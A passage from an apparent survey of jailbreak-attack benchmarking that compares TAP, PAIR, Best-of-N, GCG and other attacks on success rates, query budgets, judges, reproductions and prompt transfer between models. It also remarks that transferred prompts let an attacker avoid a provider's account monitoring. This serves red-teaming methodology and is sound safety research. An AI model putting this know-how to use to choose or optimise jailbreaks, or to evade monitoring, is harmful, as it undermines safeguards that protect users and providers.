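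*Tempest* (2025) reports success rates of 92% to 100% on the JailbreakBench requests, with 44 to 52 queries per success. It lists TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo as 36%, but that figure comes from HarmBench, which used different requests, as stated in a note to the table. The TAP paper reports 84% for the same target. The difference between the *Tempest* and TAP success rates therefore combines the effects of a new method, the use of a conversation and a different list of requests.

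*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* compares its attacker, DialTree, with TAP and PAIR on 200 HarmBench requests and 12 target models. DialTree's average success rate was 81.5%, compared with about 22% for TAP and about 18% for PAIR. But DialTree used tree search only during training, on 500 other requests against a small Llama model. In the test, it used conversations of up to five turns without tree search. Its lead comes from training and conversation, so it is not evidence that tree search at test time justifies the queries it uses.

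TAP beat PAIR on 10 of the 12 targets in the same experiment. PAIR did better on o3-mini (11.5% to 6.5%) and Llama-3.1-8B (33.5% to 29.5%). Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, as are several of TAP's leads, such as 20% to 18% on GPT-4o.

### Reproductions by other researchers

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (*Jailbreak Foundry*, 2026) made the most systematic attempt to reproduce published results. They had AI agents turn 30 attacks into working code and ran each with settings as close as possible to the original paper's. PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 was 64%, compared with 62% in its original paper, and TAP's on GPT-4o was 86%, compared with 94% in its original paper. TAP's eight-point shortfall is well within the uncertainty of a 50-request test. Across all 30 attacks, the average gap in either direction was 5.7 points.

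The reproduction supports the two original success rates but does not test TAP's lead over PAIR, because the two methods had different targets. The table lists TAP's results on three models that several papers tested, and PAIR's results where the same paper reports them.

| Target | Source | Requests | TAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | Mehrotra and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | 76% | 56% |
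| GPT-3.5 | Schwartz and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | 78% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Zhao and colleagues | 520 from AdvBench | 17% | 36% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Mehrotra and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | 84% | 44% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | HarmBench, cited in *Tempest* | HarmBench | 36% | – |
| GPT-4o | Mehrotra and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | 94% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | Fang and colleagues | AdvBench | 86% | – |
| GPT-4o | *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* | 200 from HarmBench | 20% | 18% |

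The reruns that stayed close to the original set-up gave similar results, so the original numbers do not seem to be a fluke. The much lower results come from experiments with different requests, judges or limits. The drop on GPT-4o from 94% to 20% is too large for sampling error, but the published details do not show how much each change contributed. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o during this period.

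Small differences in code can matter too. Fang and colleagues had their agents implement five attacks, both from the paper alone and with access to the official code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, and for one attack the gap was almost 49 points. Researchers who reimplement an older method as a baseline can therefore unintentionally make it look much weaker than it is.

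Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks on ten models, with GPT-4o as the judge. TAP scored 0% on GPT-5.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI. He and colleagues measured 50% for TAP on the slightly older GPT-5, with a limit of 20 queries. The two experiments used different requests and perhaps different attackers, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that OpenAI had fixed the weakness. Other attacks still worked on GPT-5.1, the strongest 94% of the time. One of the 30 attacks succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B, which had resisted every method in the TRAP experiment. A score of 0% under TAP or PAIR is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist other attacks.

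## Comparisons at equal query budgets

When every attack gets the same number of queries, TAP still beats PAIR in most published tests. Whether TAP also beats a much simpler method that makes random changes to the request and keeps trying depends on the target and the number of queries allowed.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). A judge that makes different errors on different models violates measurement validity. Unequal numbers of attempts violate conceptual coherence, even if the judge is perfect.

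Comparing jailbreak success rates at different query budgets is like comparing survival rates over different periods in a medical trial. If a larger share of patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on an old one, this doesn't show that the new drug is better, however many patients took part, because fewer people die in two years than in three.

Their main example involves GCG and Generation Exploitation, an attack that samples many responses to an unchanged request. The paper that introduced Generation Exploitation reported success rates on Llama-2-13B of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective. But GCG was scored on one response per request, and Generation Exploitation on the best of 392. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of being a jailbreak, 392 independent responses include at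 least one with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The two rates therefore don't establish that Generation Exploitation is the better attack, though it may be.

Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how much repeated sampling alone raises the success rate. When they sampled 49 responses per request, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under most settings, but the rate for the best of 49 rose as the settings made the model's word choice more random. In another test, they sent 160 requests to Llama-2-7B unchanged, sampled 50 responses to each, and found at least one success for 83% of the requests. The study that supplied the requests had tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts each, and its best result on the same model was 88%.

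The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable. The requests were also easy. Many were not really harmful, and a single response to each unchanged request already gave a 31% success rate. Even so, the result shows why an attack that gets 50 attempts should be compared with a baseline that also gets 50.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on 50 AdvBench requests. Llama-2-7B complied with none of them when asked once. When it was asked 100 times, the paper's stricter judge found a jailbreak for half of the requests, although some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated.

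Nguyen and colleagues also show that changing the number of responses an attack can use can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna-7B, an attack that rewrites requests led an attack that uses a fixed template by 32 percentage points. The rewriting attack could use up to 25 responses per request, while the template attack used one. When each could use five, the template attack led by 50 points. For this comparison, the researchers also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

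Even at equal query budgets, success rates from two papers aren't comparable if the papers define success differently. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) distinguishes two success rates for a tree search. The first counts a request as a success if any final prompt in the tree works, and the second only if the prompt that the search returns works. If only one of 12 final prompts works and the search returns a different one, the request is a success only under the first definition.

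*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports success rates for both one attempt and the maximum number of queries. One attack on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeds 12% of the time with one attempt and 44% with the maximum. TAP's two rates are identical on each of the six targets, including Claude Sonnet 4 (17%) and GPT-4o (36%), probably because the researchers scored only one final prompt from each tree. If so, the TAP figures are not comparable with rates that count a success anywhere in the search.

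### Fair-ASR and the Best-of-N baseline

He et al. designed the Fair-ASR protocol to compare black-box attacks on equal terms. Every attack gets the same maximum number of queries per request, and the same judge evaluates the responses. The search stops at the first response the judge accepts. Refusals, blocked responses and warm-up queries all count towards the limit. The researchers record when each success occurs, so they can report the success rate at every limit from 1 to 100 queries.

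The main tests cover 11 attacks on five targets. Seven of the attacks, including TAP and PAIR, use an attacker model, and three use fixed templates. The last, Best-of-N, resends a request with new random surface changes until it succeeds or runs out of queries. The targets are two sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of GPT-OSS, and GPT-4o. Llama Guard 4, a newer version of the safety classifier used in the PAIR paper, judges the responses.

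Best-of-N is a useful baseline because it uses neither the target's responses nor an attacker model. If TAP cannot beat it with the same number of queries, TAP's refinement and pruning have gained nothing on that target. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend Best-of-N as a stronger baseline than repeatedly resending the original request.

The random changes also ensure that the attempts differ. He and colleagues set the targets to always choose their most likely next word, so an unchanged prompt would get nearly the same response on every attempt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) discovered this problem in their own experiment, described in *Depth, Not Breadth*. They had sent one fixed prompt 100 times to a model with such settings, which effectively repeated a single attempt. They recommend counting the distinct responses to each request as a check.

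### Results with up to 100 queries

The table shows the success rates on the 200 HarmBench requests when each attack could send up to 100 queries per request.

| Target | TAP | PAIR | Best-of-N |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.5% | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.5% | 74.5% | 93.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.0% | 41.0% | 92.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5% | 30.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 78.5% | 54.5% |
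| Average | 70.3% | 60.8% | 81.3% |

Best-of-N has the highest average of the three, but its lead comes entirely from the two GPT-OSS models. On the other three targets, TAP averages 90% and Best-of-N averages 81%. TAP's lead on GPT-4o is about 30 percentage points. A different choice of targets could have reversed the overall ranking, so the averages do not show that Best-of-N's random variation is generally the stronger attack.

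He and colleagues suggest that very uniform refusals from the GPT-OSS models may have hampered another attack that learns from responses. The same could be true of TAP, because its ranking step is little help when all refusals look alike. Uniform refusals do not hamper Best-of-N, which does not learn from responses.

The number of queries matters as much as the choice of targets. This table gives the average success rates across the same five models on the 100 JailbreakBench requests:

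| Queries allowed | TAP | PAIR | Best-of-N |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 16.4% | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 36.4% | 29.8% | 27.2% |
| 10 | 45.2% | 36.8% | 38.4% |
| 30 | 59.6% | 43.0% | 59.6% |
| 50 | 65.4% | 47.8% | 68.8% |
| 100 | 71.6% | 54.4% | 78.6% |

TAP leads Best-of-N at 10 queries, ties with it at 30 and trails it at 50. A comparison at a single budget would therefore favor TAP at 10 queries but Best-of-N at 100. The gap at 50 queries is small enough to be due to chance, since each rate would have a margin of error of about four points even if the 500 request-target pairs were independent.

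Some other attacks beat both methods. ReNeLLM, which is not the rewriting attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested, averaged 98.7% on HarmBench with about four queries per request. Two of the three sets of fixed templates averaged 88.5% and 90.7%; one contains only five templates and the other eight. The third set averaged 24.1%. These counts exclude the work of designing the templates, which anyone can now reuse. TAP's success rate against a target is therefore a poor guide to that target's resistance to published attacks in general.

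### Queries and attacker calls

TAP usually needs fewer queries than PAIR to reach a given success rate, but it makes more calls to the attacker model. He et al. measured this trade-off on Llama-3.1-8B with the JailbreakBench requests. For each success rate, the table shows the smallest query limit at which each attack reached it and the average number of attacker calls per request under that limit.

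| Success rate reached | TAP: query limit | TAP: attacker calls | PAIR: query limit | PAIR: attacker calls |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 2 | 7.4 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 60% | 8 | 16.6 | 13 | 7.1 |
| 90% | 89 | 58.5 | Not reached | – |

To reach a 60% success rate, TAP needed a limit of 8 queries instead of 13, but it made 9.5 more attacker calls per request. These counts exclude the off-topic checks, so they understate TAP's extra work.

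TAP makes sense against a closely monitored target, while someone who pays for every attacker call but isn't monitored might prefer PAIR. Best-of-N costs the least per query because it makes no attacker calls, so it makes sense when extra queries carry little risk.

The same trade-off is more extreme for ReNeLLM. It reached a 60% success rate with one query per request and 17.5 attacker calls, and 90% with four queries and 30.3 attacker calls. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-70B, with HarmBench requests and a different attacker, it reached 60% with one query and 3.8 attacker calls, while TAP needed three queries and 6.7 attacker calls.

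### Weaknesses of the comparison

He and colleagues ran PAIR as one chain of up to 100 rounds, although its developers chose 30 chains of three rounds because long chains worked poorly. The Fair-ASR results therefore probably understate what PAIR can do with 50 or 100 queries. PAIR's success rate on JailbreakBench rose by only 18 points between 10 and 100 queries, compared with 26 for TAP and 40 for Best-of-N.

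The gap at one query is also suspicious. TAP broke 16.4% of requests with its first query and PAIR broke 0.8%, although both sent a prompt that the same attacker model had written before seeing any response. Branching and ranking cannot affect the first query, so TAP's only built-in advantage there is the off-topic check. That check alone could explain the gap only if about 95% of PAIR's first prompts were off-topic. He and colleagues adapted TAP from its official code and PAIR from a separate toolkit, so other differences between the two programs, such as the attacker's instructions, probably contributed. Some of TAP's lead may therefore not come from tree search.

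The attacker models had only about seven billion parameters. A weak attacker limits TAP and PAIR but not Best-of-N, so a stronger one might have changed the ranking. When the researchers replaced Qwen2.5-7B with Mistral-7B, PAIR's average on JailbreakBench rose from 54.4% to 62.6% and TAP's fell from 71.6% to 68.8%, which cut TAP's lead from 17 percentage points to 6. Across both attackers and both request lists, TAP beat PAIR fairly consistently, in 17 of 20 comparisons, but the size of its lead varied.

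The researchers used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty from the choice of requests. For two of the five targets, they drew 2,000 new lists at random from the original requests, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the success rates for each list. The curves kept the same general shape. But the bootstrap reuses the original responses and verdicts, so it doesn't measure how much the results would change if someone reran the attacks or replaced the judge.

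Best-of-N's results differ between the two sets of tests, although He and colleagues describe them as identical. The method doesn't use an attacker model, so its results should not depend on one. Its HarmBench average is 81.3% in one set and 78.4% in the other, and its success rate on GPT-OSS-20B falls from 92.0% to 85.5%. Either the second set was a rerun, in which case chance alone can move the rate for a single target by more than six points, or there is a reporting error.

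At least one published query count is wrong. In the Mistral tests on JailbreakBench, TAP reportedly averaged 18.1 queries on GPT-4o, where it failed on 29 of 100 requests. Each failure counts as 100 queries, so the failures alone bring the average to 29, and the true figure must be at least that.

The judge is another possible source of error. Zhang and colleagues avoided safety classifiers as judges because a classifier can react to a harmful request that a response only repeats. In some of their tests, a classifier's results differed from another judge's by up to 40 percentage points. The difference was smaller in the Fair-ASR results, where He and colleagues scored one set of eight templates on the GPT-OSS models with two judges. The success rates were 89% with Llama Guard 4 and 86% with GPT-4o on the smaller model, and 82% and 76% on the larger. No such check is available for TAP and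 Best-of-N at the same query limit.

### A comparison with PAIR's standard settings

Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, avoid two of these weaknesses. They gave PAIR its standard 30 chains of three rounds and used a larger attacker, Mixtral 8x7B. They also had separate judges produce the final scores. With 10 queries per request, TAP beat PAIR in all 13 of their comparisons, which cover five open models on two request lists and three closed models on one. On the 100 AdvBench requests, TAP averaged 72.6% on the open models and PAIR 58.8%.

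The final judge saw only one response per request. This was the response that stopped the search or, if the search had not yet stopped, the highest-scoring of the first 10. These rates therefore measure how often the search both finds a jailbreak and selects it for the final judge, whereas Fair-ASR counts any response that the judge accepts. The two are not directly comparable, even at the same query limit.

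Ten queries are also too few for PAIR's design to matter much. It is not clear in what order the researchers ran PAIR's 30 chains, but if they ran them side by side, the first 10 queries were all first attempts. TAP can use at most four queries in its first round, so at least six of its 10 would have been refinements. The result would then be evidence that an early round of refinement and pruning is more useful than additional first attempts. This would contrast with the Google DeepMind experiment, in which repeating the first round did better than refining.

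Tan and colleagues also found that TAP's advantage depends heavily on the attacker model. When they replaced Mixtral with Vicuna-13B in attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, TAP's success rate fell from 76% to 32% and PAIR's fell from 57% to 37%. Chance could explain PAIR's new five-point lead, but not TAP's 44-point drop. The drop is surprising because Mehrotra and colleagues also used Vicuna-13B as the attacker in the experiments where TAP clearly beat PAIR.

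The HarmBench classifier labeled more of TAP's responses than PAIR's as successful jailbreaks, but TAP's responses were hardly more useful to an attacker as measured by StrongREJECT. On the AdvBench requests, the mean StrongREJECT score across the open models was 0.725 for TAP and 0.716 for PAIR.

### Results on models from 2025 and 2026

He et al. also included Best-of-N, but not PAIR, in their 20-query JailbreakBench test of three newer closed models, whose graded scores appeared earlier. GPT-4o replaced Llama Guard 4 as the judge, and a response counted as a success only if it got the top score on a five-point scale.

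| Target | TAP | Best-of-N | ReNeLLM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 7% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 2% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 12% | 21% |

TAP beat Best-of-N on all three models, by large margins on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the attacker's work clearly helped on these targets. The 20-query limit also favours TAP, since Best-of-N did best at larger limits in the earlier tests, but Best-of-N was improving slowly here. Its average success rate rose from 4.3% at 10 queries to 7.0% at 20, while TAP's rose from 20.3% to 35.0%. TAP was still finding new jailbreaks at a steady rate when the test ended, so it could probably do much better on these models with 100 queries.

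No single attack gives a reliable ranking of the three targets. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked by far the most resistant under TAP and the least resistant under ReNeLLM.

Combining these figures with the earlier ones is risky because the judge changed. TAP's success rate on GPT-OSS-20B was 60% with 20 queries and GPT-4o as the judge, but 56% with 100 queries and Llama Guard 4 as the judge. Extra queries cannot reduce the success rate within a single run, so either GPT-4o accepted some responses that Llama Guard 4 would have rejected, or the two runs differed by chance.

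The newest models in the published TAP tests are Claude Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.1, both from Anthropic. Tan and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 100 AdvBench requests. With 10 queries per request, TAP succeeded on 15% and PAIR on 2%. The 95% ranges, about 9% to 23% and 1% to 7%, do not overlap. With 40 queries, TAP reached 25%. At 10 queries, both methods succeeded much more often on two older lightweight models. TAP reached 62% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 67% on GPT-4.1 mini, while PAIR reached 22% and 39%.

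*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports confirmed TAP success rates of 8.5% on Opus 4.8, 5.0% on Fable 5 and 8.8% on Fable 5.1, far below the 43% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a separate test. But the tests used different requests and attackers, and Franco counted only jailbreaks that the panel of judges confirmed, so the difference does not show how much Anthropic's models improved.

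Much of the difference in overall success rates between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 comes from how often they answered, since an empty response cannot be a jailbreak. Across the TAP and one-shot persuasion tests, Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91% of attempts and Fable 5 in 56%. Among answered attempts, TAP succeeded on 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1, so Fable 5 was not much harder to jailbreak once it replied. The overall rates are still the better measure of what an attacker can get, because not answering is also a form of protection.

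Fable 5.1 may look weaker than Fable 5 partly because Franco attacked it with a newer model. The first round of tests used an uncensored Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and the Fable 5.1 round used a later one with 27 billion. Franco didn't repeat the Fable 5 tests with the newer attacker.

The persuasion attack makes one attempt at each request, so it can also be compared with TAP at small query limits. The more successful attack differed between two versions of the same model. On Fable 5.1, the persuasion attack succeeded on 7.6% of requests, while TAP's first round, which can use three queries, succeeded on about 4.7%. On Fable 5, the persuasion attack succeeded on only 0.4% and TAP's first round on about 3.2%. The TAP figures predate the panel's review, so they may be slightly too high or too low.

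### Predicting success at larger budgets

Running thousands of attempts per request is expensive, so a tester may want to predict the result from fewer. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to do this for attacks that make repeated independent attempts.

Predicting the success rate after many attempts requires knowing how the chance of success varies between requests, not only the average for one attempt. Suppose the average is 10%. If every request has a 10% chance on each attempt, 100 attempts will break practically all of them. If a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate will still be 10% after 100 attempts.

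Feng and colleagues assume that each request has a fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. They make a limited number of attempts at each request, count the successes, and find the curve that best fits the counts. For a large number of attempts N, the model then gives

ASR@N ≈ 1 − c × N^(−α)

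where c and α come from the fitted curve. If the tester has already measured the success rate at n attempts, the formula can start from that measurement:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

For example, suppose that an attack breaks 60% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. The predicted rate at 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%. With α at 0.2, it is only 75%. A small α means that many requests have a chance close to zero, so extra attempts help less. (One sentence in the paper has this relationship the wrong way round, but its formulas are consistent.)

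Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two targets and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points and a maximum error of about six. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true probability of success, had an average error of 12 points.

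The simpler method fails because it treats a request with no successes so far as impossible to break. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the probability that all attempts fail is 61% after 100 attempts but less than 1% after 1,000. The fitted curve allows for requests with a low but nonzero chance of success.

The predictions also depend on the curve having the right shape. Zhang and colleagues applied a variant of the method to an attack on a defended Llama model. The fitted curve gave a success rate of 55% at 100 attempts, where they had measured 67%, and predicted only 64.5% at 1,000. In their data, some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others rarely succeeded, a pattern that one Beta curve could not fit. They had modified the model and used a different fitting procedure, so this is not a direct test of Feng and colleagues' method. For instance, the version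 that starts from a measured success rate could not have missed that measurement. Still, the result shows that a tester should check the curve against existing data before using it for prediction.

### Can the method predict a tree search?

A TAP search violates the assumption that attempts are independent. Each prompt depends on earlier prompts and the target's responses to them, so the chance of success can rise when refinement works and fall when the attacker drifts or repeats itself. Prompts from the same parent also tend to succeed or fail together. TAP stops at its first success, whereas the method needs the number of successes in a fixed number of attempts. None of the three attacks that Feng and colleagues tested is a tree search.

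The formula can still match a tree search's results by coincidence. With α estimated from TAP's JailbreakBench averages at 10 and 30 queries, it predicts 71.1% at 100 queries, close to the measured 71.6%. For Best-of-N, whose attempts fit the assumption much better, the same calculation gives 74.6%, but the measured rate is 78.6%. On the three newer closed models, the formula predicts about 27% at 20 queries from TAP's averages at 5 and 10 queries (12.7% and 20.3%), but TAP reached 35%. The formula is less accurate for so few queries, so these misses alone do not show that dependence between attempts caused them.

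If refinement did not help and each request had a fixed chance of success per attempt, the easy requests would succeed first, and the success rate among the remaining requests would tend to fall with each later block of queries. On the three closed models, TAP succeeded on 12.7% of the requests in its first five queries, then on 8.7%, 11.2% and 8.2% of those remaining in the next three blocks of five. The rise in the third block is consistent with refinement helping, but it reflects 27 successes compared with 23 in the second block, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

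A tester can avoid the problem by treating a complete TAP search as one attempt. Separate searches on the same request are independent as long as the attacker carries nothing over between them. If one search has a 30% chance of succeeding on a request, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Feng and colleagues' method could then estimate the success rate for a large number of searches, although each attempt would use many queries. The same approach suits PAIR's standard setup, because its chains do not share information, so each can count as one attempt. It would not suit GAP, which carries successful prompts over from one request to the next.

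## Whether prompts found on one model work on another

Prompts that jailbreak one model often jailbreak others, but the success rate depends heavily on the two models. About two-thirds of the prompts that TAP found on GPT-4 also worked on GPT-4o. Only one in seven of those it found on Vicuna-13B worked on GPT-4, and none from any source worked on Llama-2-7B.

### How a transfer test works

The tester runs a search on one model, the source, and keeps the prompts that succeeded. The tester then sends each one, unchanged, to another model, and a judge scores the responses.

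transfer rate = prompts that also work on the new model ÷ prompts sent to it

If a search finds successful jailbreak prompts for 40 of 50 requests on the source model, and 10 of those 40 prompts also work on the new model, the transfer rate is 25%.

A transfer test sends each prompt found on one model to a new model once, unchanged. Rerunning the search on the new model, which lets the attacker adapt to that model's responses, usually finds far more jailbreaks. When Mehrotra and colleagues sent PaLM-2 the 45 prompts that TAP had found on GPT-4, 12 worked, but TAP found jailbreaks for 98% of the requests when it searched against PaLM-2 directly.

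Papers also differ in which prompts they send to the target model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), which studies instructions hidden in the material that an AI agent reads, sends only attacks that worked at least some of the time on the source model. Other papers send every prompt. Sending only successful prompts misses any that fail on a well-defended source but would succeed on a weaker model, which *SoK* (2026) points out can happen.

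### Transfer of TAP and PAIR prompts

Mehrotra and colleagues took the jailbreaks they found on Vicuna-13B, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo in their main experiment and tried them on their other targets, with GPT-4 as the judge. Each search had stopped at its first success, so they had one prompt for each request on which the method succeeded. The table shows some of the results.

| Source | New target | TAP | PAIR |
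|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 31 of 45 (69%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| GPT-4 | Vicuna-13B | 29 of 45 (64%) | 23 of 30 (77%) |
| GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | 5 of 45 (11%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | 0 of 45 | 0 of 30 |
| Vicuna-13B | GPT-4 | 7 of 49 (14%) | 8 of 47 (17%) |
| Vicuna-13B | GPT-4o | 20 of 49 (41%) | 10 of 47 (21%) |

For both TAP and PAIR, prompts found on GPT-4 worked on Vicuna several times as often as prompts found on Vicuna worked on GPT-4. The two methods' prompts from GPT-4 transferred about equally well, with 44% of TAP's attempts and 46% of PAIR's succeeding across all eight new targets.

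### Transfer rates and requests broken

The transfer rate ignores requests that the search never broke on the source. To count those as failures too, multiply by the source success rate:

share of all requests broken = source success rate × transfer rate

TAP jailbroke GPT-4 on 90% of the 50 requests, and PAIR did so on 60%. Their successful prompts transferred to GPT-4o at nearly the same rate, but TAP had more of them, so its transferred prompts worked for 62% of all requests, compared with 38% for PAIR. The share of all requests is the relevant measure for someone with a fixed list of requests, while the transfer rate is better for studying the prompts themselves.

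Against Claude 3 Opus, PAIR scored higher than TAP on both measures. PAIR succeeded on seven requests (14% of the total) and TAP on five (10%). With prompts from GPT-4 Turbo, PAIR had seven successes and TAP had six. Differences of one or two prompts could easily be due to chance, so the safest reading is that neither method transferred well to this model.

### Do easy requests raise PAIR's rate?

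Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that PAIR may succeed only on requests that are easy to jailbreak on any model, which would make its prompts more likely to transfer. A weaker method could therefore have a higher transfer rate but fewer successes on the new model. Suppose a list has 25 easy requests, whose prompts transfer 80% of the time, and 25 hard ones, whose prompts transfer 40% of the time. A method that succeeds only on the easy requests has a transfer rate of 80%, with 20 successes on the new model, while one that succeeds on all 50 has a rate of 60%, with 30 successes.

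The Vicuna results partly test this idea. Both methods broke nearly every request on Vicuna (49 for TAP and 47 for PAIR), so the requests PAIR broke were hardly easier than those TAP broke. If easy requests had been helping PAIR, it should do relatively worse with Vicuna as the source, and it did. Across the eight new targets, 25% of TAP's attempts from Vicuna succeeded, compared with 16% of PAIR's.

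A direct test would compare the two methods only on requests that both had broken, but the published counts are not detailed enough for that. If TAP broke all 30 of the requests that PAIR broke on GPT-4, then between 16 and 30 of TAP's 31 transfers to GPT-4o came from those requests. PAIR had 19 transfers, which is within that range, so either method could have done better on the shared requests.

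### Ten verdicts for each prompt

The transfer results also depend on a lenient scoring rule. GPT-4's verdicts on the same material varied, so Mehrotra and colleagues had it judge each transferred prompt ten times and counted a success if any verdict was positive. Extra verdicts, like extra queries, give the judge more chances to mistake a harmless response for a successful jailbreak.

Repeated verdicts on one response tend to agree, which limits the effect. The judge also rejected every Llama-2-7B response to the 285 prompts transferred from TAP, PAIR and GCG, so plain refusals caused no false successes even with ten verdicts each. Borderline responses are more likely to cause them. The same rule applied to all three methods, so it should distort comparisons between them less than comparisons with the direct success rates, which do not use it.

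### Fewer queries to the new model

Reusing prompts found on another model succeeds on fewer requests than searching against the new model directly, but it takes far fewer queries to that model. Trying the 45 prompts that TAP found on GPT-4 on GPT-4o takes 45 queries and yields 31 successes, or about 1.5 queries per success. TAP needed 17 queries per success when it searched against GPT-4o directly.

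The difference is larger for Claude 3 Opus. The 49 prompts from Vicuna produced four successes, or one for every 12 queries, while direct search took 194 queries per success. The Vicuna prompts worked for only 8% of the requests, compared with 60% for direct search, and four successes under a lenient rule are weak evidence. But Vicuna is an open model that anyone can run privately, so Anthropic would have seen only 49 suspicious prompts instead of thousands. Account monitoring is therefore a weaker defence against an attacker who will accept whichever requests happen to transfer.

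### PAIR's own transfer results

Chao and colleagues had already run a transfer test in the first version of the PAIR paper, with the same 50 requests and the same judge. Most of their rates for PAIR are lower than those in the later test. Of the prompts found on GPT-4, 60% worked on Vicuna and 43% on GPT-3.5, compared with 77% and 63% in the later test. Of the prompts found on Vicuna, 6% worked on GPT-4, compared with 17%.

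The first PAIR paper doesn't mention taking ten verdicts, which may explain part of the gap. Chance could explain the rest, since each rate comes from 50 prompts or fewer. Both papers show the same broader pattern: prompts found on GPT-4 worked on Vicuna far more often than prompts found on Vicuna worked on GPT-4, and almost no prompts worked on Llama-2. No prompt transferred to Claude 1 or Claude 2, although PAIR succeeded on 6% of the requests when it searched on each model directly.

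### The disagreement over GCG

Reported transfer rates vary much more for GCG, the gradient-based attack that produces unreadable strings. Mehrotra and colleagues found that 4 of 50 GCG prompts (8%) from Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5. The 2024 revision of the PAIR paper gives 57%, and Zou and colleagues originally reported up to 84% on OpenAI's models.

Mazeika and colleagues took a version of GCG that tunes one string on four open models at once and tested it on two versions of GPT-3.5. Their results help explain the disagreement.

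| Experiment | GPT-3.5 version | Requests | Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Chao and colleagues, first version | Not specified | 50 from AdvBench | GPT-4 | 10% |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | June 2023 | 50 from AdvBench | GPT-4 | 8% |
| Chao and colleagues, 2024 revision | November 2023 | 100 from JailbreakBench | Llama Guard | 57% |
| Mazeika and colleagues | June 2023 | 200 from HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 46% |
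| Mazeika and colleagues | November 2023 | 200 from HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 56% |

OpenAI updating its models to resist GCG cannot be the main reason for the disagreement, although both groups that found low rates suggest it had done so. GCG did better on the newer November version than on the June version. Mazeika and colleagues also got 46% on the June version, where Mehrotra and colleagues got 8%. Tuning a string on several models probably makes it depend less on the quirks of any one model, which would explain some of that gap.

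The two versions of GPT-3.5 also differ in how often they comply without any attack. When Mazeika and colleagues sent the harmful requests unaltered, the June version complied with 16.5% of them and the November version with 35%. Much of the 57% could therefore come from requests that the November version would have answered anyway. The 8% on the June version is lower than its rate without an attack, so GCG's strings may have had no effect on it, although the lists of requests were different.

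Llama Guard, the judge, probably did not inflate the 57%, because it missed about half of the real jailbreaks when Chao and colleagues checked it. The 57% may be a share of all 100 requests rather than of the prompts that worked on Vicuna, because the revised PAIR paper elsewhere gives the same figure as GCG's ordinary success rate on GPT-3.5.

### HarmBench's transferred TAP prompts

For HarmBench's TAP-Transfer baseline, Mazeika and colleagues ran TAP once, with GPT-4 as both target and judge and Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker, and then sent the prompts to every model in the benchmark. The percentages fit a total of 199 prompts for the 200 standard requests, so the team seems to have sent prompts for almost every request, including those on which TAP had failed. The results are therefore shares of all requests, not transfer rates among only the prompts that had worked on GPT-4.

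| Target | Transferred TAP prompts | TAP run directly | PAIR run directly | Plain request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 79.9% | 52.3% | 51.5% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 66.8% | 43.7% | 38.5% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81.9% | 41.7% | 39.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 32.7% | 39.0% | 35.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.0% | 5.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
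| Zephyr-7B | 88.4% | 83.0% | 70.0% | 83.0% |
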